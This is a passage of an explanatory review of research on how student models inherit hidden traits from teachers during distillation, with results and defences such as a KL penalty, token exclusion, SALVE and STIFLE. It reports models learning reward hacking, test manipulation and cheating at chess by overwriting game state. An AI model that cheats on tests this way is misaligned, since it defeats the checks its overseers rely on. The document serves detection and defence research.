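Developers can try to prevent cheating by keeping only traces that solve the problem properly. This is worth doing, because Wang (2026) of the University of Michigan found that models can learn to manipulate tests from even a small fraction of openly cheating traces in SFT data. But a student may still learn to cheat when every trace it trains on solves the problem properly.

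*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* describes a model that became more likely to exploit its tests after training on solutions whose outcomes were all labelled correctly. The model wrote the solutions under one prompt and then trained on them under another. Azarbal reports that the effect can occur even when the training and test problems come from the same distribution. The dataset had only 146 samples, and a manual check removed two or three special-cased solutions that the automatic judge had missed.

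The solutions were honest, but the teacher's reasoning often showed a strong interest in the tests. Half the traces mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% identified one of the test cases as incorrect. In a sample of ten traces, two looked clearly suspicious, one was borderline and seven looked innocent. The student may therefore have learned partly from reasoning that a careful reader could notice, much as some safety students learned compliance from traces in which the teacher wavered before refusing. Training only on traces that never mention the tests would show how much of the effect remains.

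Number sequences can pass on cheating as well, at least when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. Dubiński and colleagues steered a teacher to cheat at computer chess, for example by overwriting the state of the game. Students trained to match its probabilities on number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers that had not been steered to cheat.

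### Reducing the transfer

Yanagisawa and colleagues reduced transfer by keeping the student close to its original behaviour early in training. They added a penalty to the usual loss:

loss = SFT loss + λ(t) × KL(original model ‖ student)

The weight λ stays at 1 during the first pass over the data, then falls steadily to zero by the end of the third. Each cell below gives the result with ordinary training, then with the penalty. The first two columns show the rise in the animal's probability, and the last shows the gain in GSM8K accuracy after training on traces, all in percentage points.

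| Student | Trait, from numbers | Trait, from traces | GSM8K gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.2 / 0.1 | 1.1 / 0.0 | 28.7 / 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.4 / 0.1 | 1.0 / −0.1 | 14.9 / 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.1 / 0.1 | 0.3 / −0.1 | 12.5 / 13.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.8 / 0.3 | 0.9 / 0.3 | 34.8 / 27.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 2.2 / 0.5 | 13.3 / 4.1 | 23.9 / 25.4 |

The penalty worked best where transfer was strongest, and a developer can use it without knowing what the trait is. It lowered the Llama student's mathematics score by about seven points. The drop might be larger for a base model learning from long traces, since that training is meant to change the model a lot. Applying the penalty only late in training worked less well, and so did paraphrasing the data.

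Another approach is to ignore the few tokens that seem to carry the trait. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found that five tokens accounted for about 70% of the trait-related signal in a typical sequence. Tang and Yen excluded from the loss the places where their two altered teachers would choose different next tokens, about 2% of the text. This reduced the gap between students by 28% for Qwen and 64% for Granite compared with excluding the same number of random tokens, with no clear drop in accuracy. The method requires a second teacher with the opposite trait, so developers can use it only for traits they already suspect.

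Tang and Yen found that having another model reword the responses did not remove the difference between their students. Further training on preferences between safer and less safe answers raised harm avoidance but also left a gap. Afterward, the Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm 65.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the original teacher's student. SFT on safety data lowered harm avoidance, and all four students they tested then avoided harm 8% of the time or less.

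### Looking for an unknown trait

A developer usually doesn't know which trait to look for. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) search for an instruction that would make the original model likely to write the suspicious dataset. If the teacher was following a hidden instruction, that instruction should fit the data best. Their method, SALVE, uses gradient descent to find the internal inputs that best fit the data, then prompts the model to put them into words.

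SALVE recovered an instruction naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number sequences from teachers with a preference for one of four animals. An earlier method built on the same idea succeeded in 17 runs, and seven other search methods failed in every run. SALVE also recovered traits from datasets that had not changed the student, so a positive result is a warning about the data but doesn't show that the student has the trait.

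It may miss traits that no short instruction can express. Dubiński and colleagues tried to reproduce their letter-counting student's ability with instructions alone, and the best instruction reached only 29.8%. A bad habit that a teacher acquires during training might be similarly hard to express in a short instruction.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, compare changes in the student's parameters instead. They train the same starting model separately on several of the teacher's datasets, each for a different task. Skills should change the parameters by different amounts in each case, while the trait should change them in much the same way. Their method, STIFLE, estimates the trait's direction as

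û ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average change and S measures how much the changes vary. Exaggerating this direction made the model mention its hidden favourite animal in unrelated answers, and removing it suppressed the preference with almost no effect on the tasks.

STIFLE always returns a direction, even when there is no trait, so a person has to test what the direction does. The method also assumes that the trait appears consistently across datasets. Egan and colleagues argue that an inconsistent trait is less dangerous because students won't acquire it reliably. But transfer varied greatly across Dang and colleagues' runs and still reached 59.8% in the worst one, which makes that argument less reassuring.

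### What inspecting the data can establish

Reading a dataset can reveal harmful content, such as open cheating, a preoccupation with test cases or wavering refusals. Removing such traces is still worthwhile, but reading the data cannot show that they are free of a teacher's traits.

In their number experiments, van der Weijden and colleagues used a simple classifier to try to tell a panda-loving teacher's sequences from ordinary ones. Given one of each, it would pick out the panda-loving teacher's sequence about 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Dang and colleagues had a language model check their filtered plans for hints of destruction. It caught all five planted destructive examples but found only one problem among 1,200 real plans. After the team removed that plan, the students' average rate of destructive choices was 41.8%, up from 35.5%. The rise is probably noise, but the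 check clearly didn't prevent the transfer.

The filter may add to the signal. It discarded 39% to 84% of the destructive teacher's plans and almost none of the controls', so the remaining plans covered a different mix of tasks than the controls' did. Even if every remaining plan was harmless, the selection as a whole could still reflect the teacher. This selection effect can't be the only cause, because transfer also occurred with larger models, where the filter kept most of the data.

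Developers therefore need to know which model wrote their traces, and to test that model as well as the student. The tests should include ambiguous decisions, because refusal tests did not detect the changes in *Imprinting*. Developers should also test every student they plan to release, because another run on the same kind of data may give different results. Even then, a good result rules out only the traits that the tests can detect.
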